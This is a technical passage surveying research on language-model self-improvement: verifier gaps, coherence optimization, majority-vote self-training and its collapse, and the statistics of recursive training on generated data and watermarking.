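Whether self-judging helps depends on how well the grades track the truth. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures the gain with the *generation-verification gap*. Let J(f) be the average accuracy of a model f, and let f′ be the same model with its responses reweighted according to a verifier's grades. The gap is J(f′) − J(f). In the simplest version, the verifier approves or rejects each response, and f′ gives only approved ones.

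Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and, when checking its own answers, approves 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of all its answers are correct and approved, and 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% are wrong and approved. So 64% of the approved answers are correct, a gap of 24 percentage points over the original 40%. The gap would be zero if the model approved correct and wrong answers at the same rate. It would be negative if the model approved wrong answers more often, and training on the approved answers would then make the model worse.

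A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also use a *relative gap*, which divides the gain on each question by the largest possible gain. In the example, the relative gap is 24/60, or 40%.

A positive gap leads to improvement only if training reproduces the filtered answers closely enough. The model's accuracy then rises by at least the gap minus the training error. Measuring the gap directly also avoids crediting self-judging with other effects of fine-tuning, such as learning the answer format a test requires.

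Song and colleagues measured the gap for base models (pretrained but not tuned further) from several families. They sampled 128 responses to each question in two sets of math problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH, and had the model grade each response once.

- For small models such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every method of grading, even though the models solved some of the problems.
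- For medium and large models, the gap was always positive when the model explained its reasoning before grading. When it only labelled responses "correct" or "incorrect", some models with up to 32 billion parameters still had no positive gap.
- With some methods of grading, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining. The absolute gap showed no similar trend.

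Most models could not improve themselves on information retrieval, or on reasoning tasks beyond their abilities. This fits the difference between factoring a number and recalling a date. Checking the factors of 8,633 by multiplying them is easier than finding them, but recognising the right date probably takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

When one model generated answers and another verified them, the gap grew with the verifier's ability and shrank with the generator's. A better generator leaves less room for improvement, and its remaining errors are probably harder to detect.

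### Why the gap closes

Song and colleagues found that when a model repeatedly trained on the answers it approved, the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, at a rate that did not depend on the model's size. The variety of the model's answers also fell.

The example suggests why. If the verifier's mistakes are fixed, it approves the same wrong answers every time. After one round of training, the model gives only approved answers, 64% of them correct. The verifier now approves everything, so its grades have no further effect. If its mistakes were random and independent, each round would remove more of the wrong answers.

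| Rounds of filtering and training | Accuracy if the verifier's mistakes are fixed | Accuracy if they are random each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 64% | 83% |
| 3 | 64% | 93% |

In the last column, each round multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong answers by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. The measured gap behaves more like the middle column. Real training may reproduce the filtered answers imperfectly, which would spread the gain over several rounds. For example, if each round closed half the distance to 64%, the remaining gap would be 12 points after one round, 6 after two and 3 after three.

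The gap can reopen only if the verifier improves at something other than approving the answers the model now gives. This may happen, because the generator and verifier are the same model and training changes both. But the approved answers contain no information about which approvals were mistaken.

### Coherence across many answers

The self-rewards described so far grade responses to one question at a time. A model can also check whether its answers to different questions are consistent with each other. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, a 2025 paper on this approach, replaces the starting model with the closest model that meets a chosen standard of coherence.

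For example, suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on one question and 0.3 on a paraphrase of it. If coherence means giving both the same probability, the closest coherent choice, measured by squared distance, is 0.6 for each. If the true answer is "yes", the average squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.16. If it is "no", the error falls from 0.45 to 0.36. The error falls by 0.09 in both cases, so this improvement requires no information about which answer is true. Because the true answer is the same for both questions, the truth is coherent, and the improvement follows from the same geometry as the misfit theorem for weak-to-strong training.

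Accuracy has no such guarantee. Before the change, the model favoured "yes" on one question and "no" on the other, so it was right on exactly one of them. Afterwards it favoured "yes" on both, so it was right on both or neither.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, extend the idea to whole sets of answers. They choose one answer for each question in a list and multiply the probability of the first answer by that of the second given the first, and so on. The set's *coherence* is the logarithm of this product. A pretrained language model can supply the probabilities, given the earlier questions and answers in its prompt.

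There are too many possible sets of answers to try them all, so Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks a question and draws a new answer given the current answers to all the others. They show that debate between models is an instance of coherence optimization, and that two other methods, in which a model labels data for itself, are closely related.

Their claim of optimality concerns a learner that has N true labels and unlimited unlabelled questions. It chooses the set of answers s that maximises

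accuracy on the N labels − √((−2 log₂ P(s) + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ))/(2N))

Here P(s) is the probability of the set under some prior, and −log₂ P(s) is its *description length*, the number of bits needed to write it down in a code based on that prior. If the prior is a pretrained model, more coherent sets have shorter descriptions. The whole expression is a lower bound on accuracy that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

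Suppose a set of answers has a description length of 100 bits and agrees with every true label. With δ = 5%, the bound guarantees about 90% accuracy from 10,000 labels, 68% from 1,000, and nothing from 100.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the prior closest to the distribution that generates the true answers gives the best worst-case guarantee of this kind. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior available in practice. The guarantee is the best only within one family of methods, and a method with a worse guarantee could still be more accurate. Their preliminary experiments compared different priors but not other kinds of regularisation.

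The theory also assumes that the coherence of a set doesn't depend on the order of the questions. This holds exactly for a Bayesian learner but only roughly for a language model with examples in its prompt. The theorem doesn't cover a closed loop, where N is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. For that case, Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture about when coherence alone gives the same result as training with labels.

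If the most coherent set of answers is false, optimizing coherence makes the model worse. In the example of the old manual, suppose the model's training text leads it to give 70% probability to the manual's critical load of 0.5 tonnes and 30% to the true value of 0.9 tonnes. Asked about each load separately, the model is right on the 60% of loads where both values give the same answer and right 30% of the time on the rest, so its average accuracy is 72%.

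The model's answers depend on one another. Once it has answered "broke" at 0.6 tonnes, only the manual fits, so "held" at 0.7 has probability zero. The only possible sets of answers are therefore the manual's, with probability 0.7, and the correct one, with probability 0.3. Optimizing coherence selects the manual's set and lowers accuracy from 72% to 60%. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would raise accuracy from 88% to 100%.

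The chosen set is perfectly consistent in both cases, just as the program in Zenil's closed loop always matched the evidence it had accepted.

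## What closed-loop experiments have found

To measure whether a closed loop makes a language model more accurate, experimenters can keep the correct answers out of training and use them only in the final test. Many also train a second copy of the model with the correct answers, to see how much less accurate the closed-loop model is.

Jiaxin Huang, Shixiang Gu and colleagues reported an early success in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022). They had a 540-billion-parameter model answer each training question several times, took the most common answer as a pseudo-label, and fine-tuned the model on the responses that reached it. Accuracy rose by 1.1 to 7.7 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Later experiments repeated the vote as training continued, so the labels changed with the model.

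### Majority vote as a reward

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used a vote among a model's own answers as the reward for reinforcement learning. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each of 16 mathematics problems. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common of the 32 and 0 if it didn't, and training made the rewarded answers more likely. In a control run, answers were rewarded for matching the true answer instead.

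The evaluation used one answer per problem from three recent mathematics competitions. At its best, the closed loop roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy. When the training problems came from MATH (12,000 problems) or older AIME competitions (919 problems), the closed loop essentially matched the control run's peak accuracy. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it reached about 75% of the control run's final accuracy.

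But on DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the control run kept improving. As accuracy fell, the reward jumped, and the model's output diverged sharply from the starting model's. After 1,200 steps, the model wrote incoherent text and gave 1 as the final answer to every problem. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH after more than two passes through the data. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

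The reward allows this outcome. If all 32 answers to any problem are 1, they agree perfectly and each earns the full reward, which is the most that a model solving every problem correctly could earn.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to a question towards 1, even if that answer is wrong. If this happened separately on each question, accuracy would level off at the accuracy of majority voting, which is usually higher than that of a single try. Accuracy can fall to nearly zero only if the model replaces correct majority answers with one answer for all questions.

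The model may still be able to solve the problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. Asked how much sucrose a solution needs, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a problem about a spinning wheel. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained by majority vote also ended up answering 0 after correct reasoning. Training with two other self-rewards collapsed there too, on both training sets tested.

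### Why wrong votes do little harm at first

In the early steps, many majority answers are wrong, yet the model improves almost as fast as it does with true answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to how training combines the questions in a batch. Each question contributes a small adjustment to the model's weights, and training applies the sum. If G is the sum with true answers, the sum with majority answers is G + E, where E comes only from the questions whose majority answer is wrong.

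The size of E depends on whether the errors point in a common direction. The sum of 100 equally long adjustments is about 10 times as long as one of them if their directions are unrelated, and 100 times as long if they all point the same way. The adjustments in G partly share a direction, so if the errors in E are unrelated, G becomes larger than E with enough questions, no matter how often the votes are wrong.

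In the simplest case, each reward is flipped at random with probability ε. The expected update is then (1 − 2ε)G, which is shorter than G but points the same way. Random label noise narrows the gap between a true rule and a wrong one by the same factor.

Wilson and colleagues tested this on answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They estimated the cosine between the expected update under a flawed reward and the one under true answers. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated.

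| Reward | Rewards that are wrong | Cosine with the true-answer update |
|---|---|---|
| True answers with random flips | 20% | about 1 |
| True answers with flips that favour short responses | 20% | 0.29 |
| True answers with flips that favour short responses | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | about 1 |

Errors that follow a pattern do more harm than random errors at the same rate. The majority vote's errors behaved like random ones because they differed from question to question.

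The same researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on identical batches of 256 questions, once with majority votes as labels and once with true answers. In the first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. By a first-order estimate, the majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76, because the other questions in the batch had far more influence than each question's own wrong label.

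Training can correct a majority answer that more voting would not change, because what a model learns from some questions can help it on others. Before training, the model had a wrong majority answer on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, a test set not included in the training data. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

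On MATH-500, training on true answers still gave better results than training on majority votes, but only slightly for single answers and much more for a vote among 64 answers. Single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7 points with majority votes and 26.2 points with true answers. The accuracy of the 64-answer vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes and to 84.5% with true answers.

A model that gives the same answer to every problem makes a shared error that does not cancel out. These results cover only the first 20 steps, so they don't show when such errors begin to dominate. Wilson and colleagues tracked the errors for nine steps and found that they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

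### Ways to delay the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. In Shafayat and colleagues' runs, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so the true answers to 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170 answers, were enough to find a good stopping point. Those answers are still an external signal.

Another remedy is to take the majority votes once, from the starting model, and keep those labels throughout training so that they can't drift towards a single answer. This kept training stable, with accuracy comparable to that from changing votes. But Wilson and colleagues found that the fixed labels, though nearly as accurate as current votes, produced much less of the update that true answers would have given.

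Shafayat and colleagues also tried training only on the third of the DAPO problems with the most decisive votes, which can be selected without knowing the true answers. Accuracy did not collapse in three passes through these problems, and it reached about the same level as training on the whole set with true answers. The reward quickly settled at around 0.9, which left little to learn from. They caution that longer training might still lead to collapse.

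*Co-rewarding* words each question in two ways and uses the model's answers to each wording as labels for the other. This was more stable than majority-vote training on either wording alone, or on both without swapping labels. The method resembles co-training, although two wordings of a question are far from independent. It does not remove the shortcut, because a model that answered 0 to both wordings would still earn the full reward.

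### Knights and Knaves

A model can also judge its answers one at a time instead of counting them. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this on Knights and Knaves puzzles. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which from their statements. Each puzzle has exactly one solution and gets harder with more people.

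The basic method has four steps:

1. The model writes eight answers to each puzzle.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, judges each answer "correct" or "incorrect" 16 times.
3. An answer counts as good if at least 60% of its verdicts are "correct", and as bad if at least 60% are "incorrect". The procedure discards the rest.
4. Training makes the good answers to each puzzle more likely relative to the bad ones.

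The control runs used the true solution, instead of the model's own verdicts, to determine which answers were good. Everything else stayed the same, so the difference in results measures how much worse the model's verdicts work than the true solution.

Raising the threshold makes the labels more accurate but leaves fewer of them. Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time and its verdicts are independent. With a threshold of 60%, the rule labels 59% of the answers and gets 90% of those labels right. With a threshold of 80%, it labels only about 7% of the answers but gets nearly 99% of those labels right.

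A language model's repeated verdicts on the same answer are not independent. A judge whose verdicts were independent and right 60% of the time would approve 53% of correct answers and 6% of wrong ones at the 60% threshold. In a test on 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, Gemma 3 4B, a model with four billion parameters, approved 52% of the correct ones and 42% of the wrong ones. Repeating the question removed few of its mistakes.

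Those rates still favor correct answers in the training data. When the model judges a correct and a wrong answer separately and approves only one, it approves the correct one about 60% of the time. For the one-billion-parameter version, which approved 32% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, the figure is only 52%. This would explain why the smaller model had almost nothing to learn from its own verdicts.

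| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own revisions | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |

All figures are for one round of training. The "own verdicts" figures for the Gemma models come from the best of four thresholds. For the 1B model, the other three thresholds lowered accuracy.

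In the "own revisions" method, the model criticises an answer and then rewrites it, for up to four rounds. It is then trained on the pairs in which it rejected one version and approved the next. In a sample of 100 answers by Gemma 3 4B, one revision corrected 27 wrong answers and made 12 right ones wrong. The 1B model corrected and spoiled similar numbers of answers, especially on harder puzzles, so revising gained little. The 12B model revised well enough to get 87% of the improvement that training on true answers gave.

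Qwen2.5-7B is larger than Gemma 3 4B but got only 16% of that improvement with either method, so size is not the only thing that matters.

### Harder puzzles and more rounds

These models trained only on puzzles with two or three people, but the test puzzles had up to eight. Some of what Gemma 3 4B learned carried over to the harder puzzles. Qi and colleagues also tried further rounds, either on the same puzzles or on puzzles with four or five people.

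| Training of Gemma 3 4B | All puzzles | Puzzles with 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| One round, own verdicts | 40.7% | 17.5% |
| Three rounds on the same puzzles, own verdicts | 44.1% | 19.7% |
| Easy then harder puzzles, own verdicts | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| One round, true answers | 46.6% | 21.4% |
| Easy then harder puzzles, own verdicts then true answers | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Easy then harder puzzles, true answers both times | 53.3% | 28.2% |

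Qi and colleagues put the remaining gap at 8 to 13 points, measured against the 53.3% in the last two rows. Some of that gap comes from comparing one round with two. When the rounds are matched, the gap is 5.9 points after one round and 8.5 after two. In both cases, using the model's own verdicts produced about 62% as much improvement as using true answers.

The order of the labels mattered too. Training first on the model's own verdicts led to the same final accuracy as training first on true answers, as long as the model then trained on true answers for the harder puzzles. When the true answers came first, a second round with the model's own verdicts added at most 1.4 points. This suggests that the model's own verdicts can replace true answers only early in training.

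The judge improved along with the generator. After one round, Gemma 3 4B approved 62% of correct answers and 18% of wrong ones. Later rounds still helped a little, perhaps because the improved judge didn't keep approving the same mistakes.

Training mostly made the model more likely to give answers it could already find. Over three rounds, single-answer accuracy rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 tries rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. Qi and colleagues take this as support for the sharpening account of self-improvement.

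The gains were smaller when the training questions were more varied. Gemma 3 4B was trained on 20,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, which includes proofs and science questions whose answers a program can't check. Its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and from 84.5% to 87.4% on word problems about tables, but did not improve on grade-school word problems. Doubling the examples to 40,000 slightly lowered accuracy on two of the tests. The training questions had no answer key, so there was no run trained on true answers to compare with.

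### Longer sums and panels of models

The most striking success came on addition, a task with a much more regular structure. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Cai and colleagues trained small models on correct sums of numbers with up to 10 digits. The models then labelled slightly longer sums, trained on their own answers, and repeated the process with longer sums until they could add 100-digit numbers.

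Mistakes could easily build up over so many steps. If each added digit made another 1% of the labels wrong and training copied every mistake, only about 40% of the labels would still be right at 100 digits. Lee and colleagues used two filters that work without knowing the correct answers. One discards answers that are suspiciously short, and the other keeps only answers on which several separately trained models agree.

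The information about longer sums was available from the start, because the rule for carrying digits is the same at any length. People also ranked the problems by difficulty, knowing that an 11-digit sum is only slightly harder than a 10-digit one, so the models didn't have to identify which problems they could learn next. Few other tasks can be ranked by difficulty so reliably.

Models can also provide signals for each other. Feng and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B together. The models answered each question in turn, and each one received the earlier answers. The last answer served as the group's answer, and the order of the models changed with each pass through the data.

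Each of the other models trains on its own response, with a weight that depends on

r = log p(group's answer | question, own response) − log p(group's answer | question)

Here, r is how much a model's response raises the probability it gives to the group's answer. A higher r means a lower weight, so models train most on the responses that raise this probability least. Feng and colleagues say this moves the models towards the group. But the formula makes a model's own response more likely, whatever that response was, so it doesn't explain why the method should work.

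After five passes, accuracy had risen by an average of 3.0 points on simultaneous equations, 2.2 on MATH problems with whole-number answers, and 4.3 on multi-step arithmetic. The accompanying theorem shows that the models' abilities never decline, but it assumes that the group's signal never gets worse than it was at the start. The theorem therefore assumes, and does not prove, that a group of models avoids reinforcing shared mistakes.

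The models trained on the questions they were later tested on, but without the answers. The control models trained with outside supervision on 500 questions from another collection, and they gained less. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of practising on the test questions. Shafayat and colleagues also trained a model on unlabelled test questions and found only limited gains over a majority vote among the model's answers before this training.

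### How much improvement survives a control

Interpreting gains of two or three points requires knowing how much a score changes without training. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B the same evaluations as the trained ones. With one answer to each of 200 problems, the untrained model appeared to learn six problems and forget nine between two tests. Its answers changed even with randomness in word choice turned off, mainly because the server processed requests in batches.

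A common measure of new ability has a similar flaw. It counts a problem as newly solvable if the original model never solved it in a fixed number of tries and the trained model solves it at least once. In one evaluation with 128 tries per problem, the original model failed to solve 25 problems from the AIME competitions. In a second evaluation, the same model solved seven of them, so the measure would count 28% of the unsolved problems as newly solvable even though the model had not changed.

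Xu and colleagues replaced the measure with a statistical test. They pooled 11 evaluations of the untrained model, 1,408 tries per problem in total, and tested whether the model did significantly better on each problem after training. When they treated each of the 11 evaluations in turn as if it came from a trained model, the test detected no improvement on any problem.

They then trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds of 256 problems each. One version trained on those of its own answers that matched its majority vote, another on those that matched the answer key, and a third on correct answers from a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. The last column below covers the 22 AIME problems that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 tries.

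| Answers used for training | Change in AIME accuracy, in points | Rarely solved problems that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers, chosen by majority vote (three runs) | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Own answers, chosen by the answer key (one run) | +1.8 | 2 |
| Correct answers from the stronger model (three runs) | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |

The three majority-vote runs differed only in their random seed, yet one of them lowered accuracy. Anyone who had done only the first run would have reported a gain of 3.3 points. Using an answer key to select the model's correct answers didn't help much either, because the model produced hardly any to keep on problems it almost never solves. The stronger model supplied correct answers to those problems.

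Training with the answer key made a clearer difference on another set of 175 problems. It raised accuracy by 5.6 to 6.9 points in all three runs, while the majority-vote runs changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points.

Average accuracy also hides losses on individual problems. Xu and colleagues followed 1,163 problems of medium difficulty for the model. After majority-vote training, the model no longer reliably solved 88 problems it had solved before, compared with typically eight for an untrained model. After training with the answer key, the number was 106, even though average accuracy rose by 5.6 points in the same run.

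They also tried the majority vote as a reward. On AIME, all three of these runs ended with the model repeating itself endlessly. In one of them, even the true accuracy of the vote on the training problems did not show that the model was failing. It rose from 77.9% to 85.1% shortly before the end, when most of the model's test answers were already running until they hit the length limit.

### Small models and checkable answers

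Except for the 540-billion-parameter model of 2022, the models trained in these closed loops had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest language models have. The results for Gemma suggest that self-judging improves with size, but they come from three models on one kind of puzzle, and the 12B model had only 6.1 points to gain from true answers. A much larger model might close the gap, or its remaining mistakes might be harder for it to recognise.

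Many of the experiments used Qwen models, which Wilson and colleagues point out can improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. A gain after majority-vote training may therefore come partly from the training process itself rather than from the labels, and a control run with random rewards is needed to separate the two effects. Wilson and colleagues also measured update directions in two Llama models, but their full training runs used only one Qwen model.

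Xu and colleagues also trained for only about 270 steps and changed only a small set of added weights, so they don't claim that longer self-training would fail to reach new problems.

Nearly all the tests used mathematics or logic puzzles with short, exact answers, because researchers need an answer key to measure the result. Self-training would be most useful on tasks without an answer key, but on those tasks researchers can't run the true-answer control or detect a collapse by measuring a drop in accuracy.

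The answer key can also affect an experiment's results without being used in training. Choosing the best of four thresholds, or the step with the highest test accuracy, uses true answers to decide which model to report. Without those answers, someone running the same loop would have to choose the threshold and the stopping point in advance. For Gemma 3 1B, three of the four thresholds made the model worse.

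## What happens over many rounds of training on one's own data

A laboratory can stop training a model on its own output when accuracy falls, but it has less control over the text it collects from the web, which increasingly includes the output of earlier models. Each generation may therefore train partly on the output of the one before, and this can continue for many rounds.

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew attention to *model collapse*, the loss of quality or diversity that such repeated training can cause. They studied the extreme case where each model trains only on its predecessor's output. Rare outcomes disappear, as in Zenil's theorem. If an outcome has probability 1/1,000, a sample of 1,000 misses it 37% of the time.

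Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that the extreme case discards the real data after the first round. They showed that the error of linear regression stays bounded if developers keep the original data and add each model's output to it. Published analyses still disagree about how serious the problem is, as Barzilai and Shamir (2025) note in *When Models Don't Collapse*, and much depends on what happens to the real data.

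### Estimating a single number

Suppose the workshop estimates the average weight of its brackets from one batch of measurements per round. Each batch's average has a random error, with variance 1 in suitable units. From the second round on, a model centred on the latest estimate generates a new batch, which replaces the old one. Each round adds a fresh error to the earlier ones. After t rounds the estimate's variance is t, so the estimate drifts without limit. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes the same drift in linear regression, for a model that answers users' questions and then learns from its own answers.

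Amin and colleagues instead keep every batch and keep adding real data. In each round after the first, a share α of the new batch comes from a distribution centred on the previous estimate, and the rest comes from real brackets. The learner isn't told which is which, and it averages all the data it has.

Let e be the error of this average after t rounds, and u the fresh random error in the latest batch. The new batch inherits a share α of the previous error and has weight 1/t in the average, so

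eₜ = ((t − 1)/t) eₜ₋₁ + (αeₜ₋₁ + uₜ)/t = ((t − 1 + α)/t) eₜ₋₁ + uₜ/t

The variance V therefore starts at 1 and follows the recursion

Vₜ = ((t − 1 + α)/t)² Vₜ₋₁ + 1/t²

| Share α from the previous estimate | Variance after 100 rounds | Variance after 10,000 rounds | After 10,000 rounds, with the previous estimate subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.25 | 0.019 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
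| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.0010 | 0.0004 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.028 | 0.0016 |
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1 |

When α is below 1/2, the variance falls as 1/t, the same rate as with purely real data, but it is larger by a factor that approaches 1/(1 − 2α). At α = 1/2, the recursion gives a rate of (ln t)/t, slightly slower than the 1/t that Amin and colleagues state. When α is above 1/2, the variance falls only as 1/t^(2(1 − α)), so halving it means multiplying the number of rounds by 4 at α = 0.75 and by 32 at α = 0.9.

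At α = 1, no real data arrive after the first round, and the variance is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which approaches π²/6, or about 1.64. Keeping the original data prevents collapse here, but the final average is still worse than the first batch alone, which has variance 1. Amin and colleagues prove that when α is somewhat below 1, a learner can also do better by giving extra weight to the first batch, which is entirely real, than by weighting all batches equally.

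A learner that knows α can do better still by subtracting α times its previous estimate from the new batch's average and dividing by 1 − α. This removes the inherited error and leaves a fresh estimate of the true average with variance 1/(1 − α)². The last column of the table is for a learner that combines these estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The variance then falls as 1/t for every α below 1.

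### A mistake that outvotes the truth

In the PAC version of the problem, the learner receives n new cases from the distribution D each round. The previous model labels each case with probability α, and otherwise the case gets its true label. The learner then runs ERM on all the labels it has received so far.

If α is below 1/2, every label is more likely to be right than wrong, even on cases the previous model gets wrong. The errors are Massart noise, and the true rule still fits best in expectation. If α is above 1/2, the previous model's errors can lead ERM to the wrong rule, as the errors in the inspector's old manual did.

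Amin and colleagues show the consequences with a rare case. Suppose the workshop tests brackets at only three loads, using the light and heavy loads 49.5% of the time each and the middle load 1% of the time. With n = 100, the first round has a 37% chance of including no test at the middle load. The data then show only that brackets held under the light load and broke under the heavy one, which allows a cut on either side of the middle load. Suppose the learner's tie-breaking rule makes it answer "broke" for the middle load, and the truth is "held".

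Each later test at the middle load gets a wrong label with probability α and a right one with probability 1 − α. ERM picks the majority label. The number of wrong labels minus the number of right ones is a *random walk* that starts at zero, rises by one with probability α and falls by one otherwise. If right labels outnumber wrong ones by the end of a round, the model switches to the correct answer, and its own labels at that load are correct from then on. But if the difference rises to one at the first such test and never returns to zero, the mistake is permanent.

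We can calculate the probability of a permanent mistake. Let q be the probability that a walk one step above zero ever reaches zero. It gets there at once with probability 1 − α. Otherwise it moves to two and has to come down two steps, each of which it manages with probability q. So

q = (1 − α) + αq²

The solutions are q = 1 and q = (1 − α)/α. For α above 1/2 the walk drifts upwards and may never return, so the second solution applies. The walk avoids zero for ever if its first step is up and it never comes back down, which has probability

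α × (1 − (1 − α)/α) = 2α − 1

At α = 0.51 this is 2%, and at α = 0.75 it is 50%.

Amin and colleagues prove that the expected error stays at or above c/(8n) in the long run, where c is this probability. For α = 0.75 and n = 100, the bound is 0.5/800, or about 0.06%. The factor of 1/8 is small enough for the bound to hold for every n of at least 2. For the three loads, a direct calculation gives 37% × 50% × 1%, or about 0.18%. This average comes from at least 18% of runs, in which the model stays wrong at the middle load forever, even though a quarter of all new labels are true.

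The theorem describes learning that stalls, which is much milder than collapse. The guaranteed error is also small when n is large, because the first round of true labels then misses only very rare cases. But if n is the same in every round, further rounds never remove that error. Classification does worse than estimating an average because true measurements always pull an average towards the truth, while ERM ignores true labels that are in the minority. The construction also works for flat boundaries in any number of dimensions.

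### Two learners that recover

The true labels are still in the data, and Amin and colleagues give two algorithms that use them to reach any desired accuracy whenever α is below 1. Both work for every class of finite VC dimension, but neither comes with a bound on its running time.

The first algorithm occasionally deploys a classifier that labels by coin flip. In the next round, a share 1 − α of the labels are true and the rest are coin flips, so a label is wrong with probability α/2. This replaces the model's systematic errors with random classification noise at a rate below 1/2. The learner runs ERM only on the labels from these rounds, which it can identify because it chose when to deploy the coin-flipping classifier. At α = 0.75 the noise rate is 37.5%, and learning takes 16 times as many labels as it would with true ones.

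The algorithm deploys the coin-flipping classifier after round t with probability 1/√(n(t + 1)), so it does so less and less often. With n = 100, it uses the labels from about 20 of the first 10,000 rounds, which is 2,000 out of a million. Up to logarithmic factors, its error is at most of order

√d/((1 − α)(nt)^(1/4))

plus smaller terms. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many rounds. Amin and colleagues also concede that it is unrealistic to release a useless model from time to time.

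The second algorithm uses the labels from every round. The learner has a copy of the previous model, so it can check that model's answers. If a label differs from the model's answer, the model can't have produced it, so the label must be true. At the middle load, the first "held" label proves that the model is wrong there, however many other labels are "broke". With α = 0.75 and n = 100, such a label arrives about once every four rounds.

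A label that matches the model's answer doesn't show whether the answer is right, because the label may come from the model or from the truth. The learner therefore has some cases where the model is certainly wrong and many where it may be right or wrong. Earlier theorems on *learning from positive and unlabelled examples* cover this situation, so the learner can identify the whole region where the model is wrong and reverse the model's answers there.

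In each stage, the algorithm deploys one model, collects disagreements, and aims to halve the error. It needs about d/ε disagreements to reach an error of ε. A model with error ε produces a disagreement with probability (1 − α)ε per case, so disagreements become rarer as the model improves, and the stage needs about d/((1 − α)ε²) cases. Up to logarithmic factors, the resulting error is at most of order √(d/((1 − α)nt)). If only the last model's error mattered, the learner could deploy a deliberately bad model until then, collect more disagreements, and reach an error of order 1/(nt).

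The second algorithm requires the value of α, which the learner could estimate by deploying "always held" for one round and "always broke" for another, because the shares of labels that contradict these two models add up to about 1 − α. The proof also assumes that true labels never contain errors. If people sometimes mislabel cases, a label that contradicts the model no longer proves that the model was wrong. Amin and colleagues leave open the case where no rule fits perfectly.

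Both guarantees weaken as α approaches 1. For each one, the table gives the number of rounds needed to reach a given error, divided by the number needed at α = 0, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| α | Coin-flipping classifier | Learning from disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 256 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 million | 100 |

At α = 1, every round after the first uses only labels produced by the previous model, so no label ever differs from that model's output. The coin-flipping classifier's labels then contain no information.

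### The value of marking generated data

Marking generated data would make much of this unnecessary. Kanabar and Gastpar (2026), in *Minimax bounds for watermarked and masked recursive discrete distribution estimation*, calculate how much marking would help a learner that estimates the probabilities of a fixed list of outcomes. If a share r of n samples is real and perfect marks show which ones, the n samples are as useful as nr real samples. Without marks, in most settings they are only as useful as about nr² real samples. The loss has the same cause as when estimating an average, where subtracting the known part and dividing by r multiplies the random error by 1/r.

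Suppose a batch of 10,000 samples contains 100 real ones. The batch is worth 100 real samples if the generated ones are perfectly marked, and about one if they are unmarked. A *watermark*, a hidden signal in generated data that a detector can look for, falls in between. If the detector is wrong 10% of the time on both real and generated samples, the batch is worth about 7.5 real samples, because the generated samples it misses still outnumber the real ones by about ten to one. Kanabar and Gastpar prove that a watermark comes close to perfect marking only if the rate at which the detector misses generated samples falls at least as fast as the share of real data.

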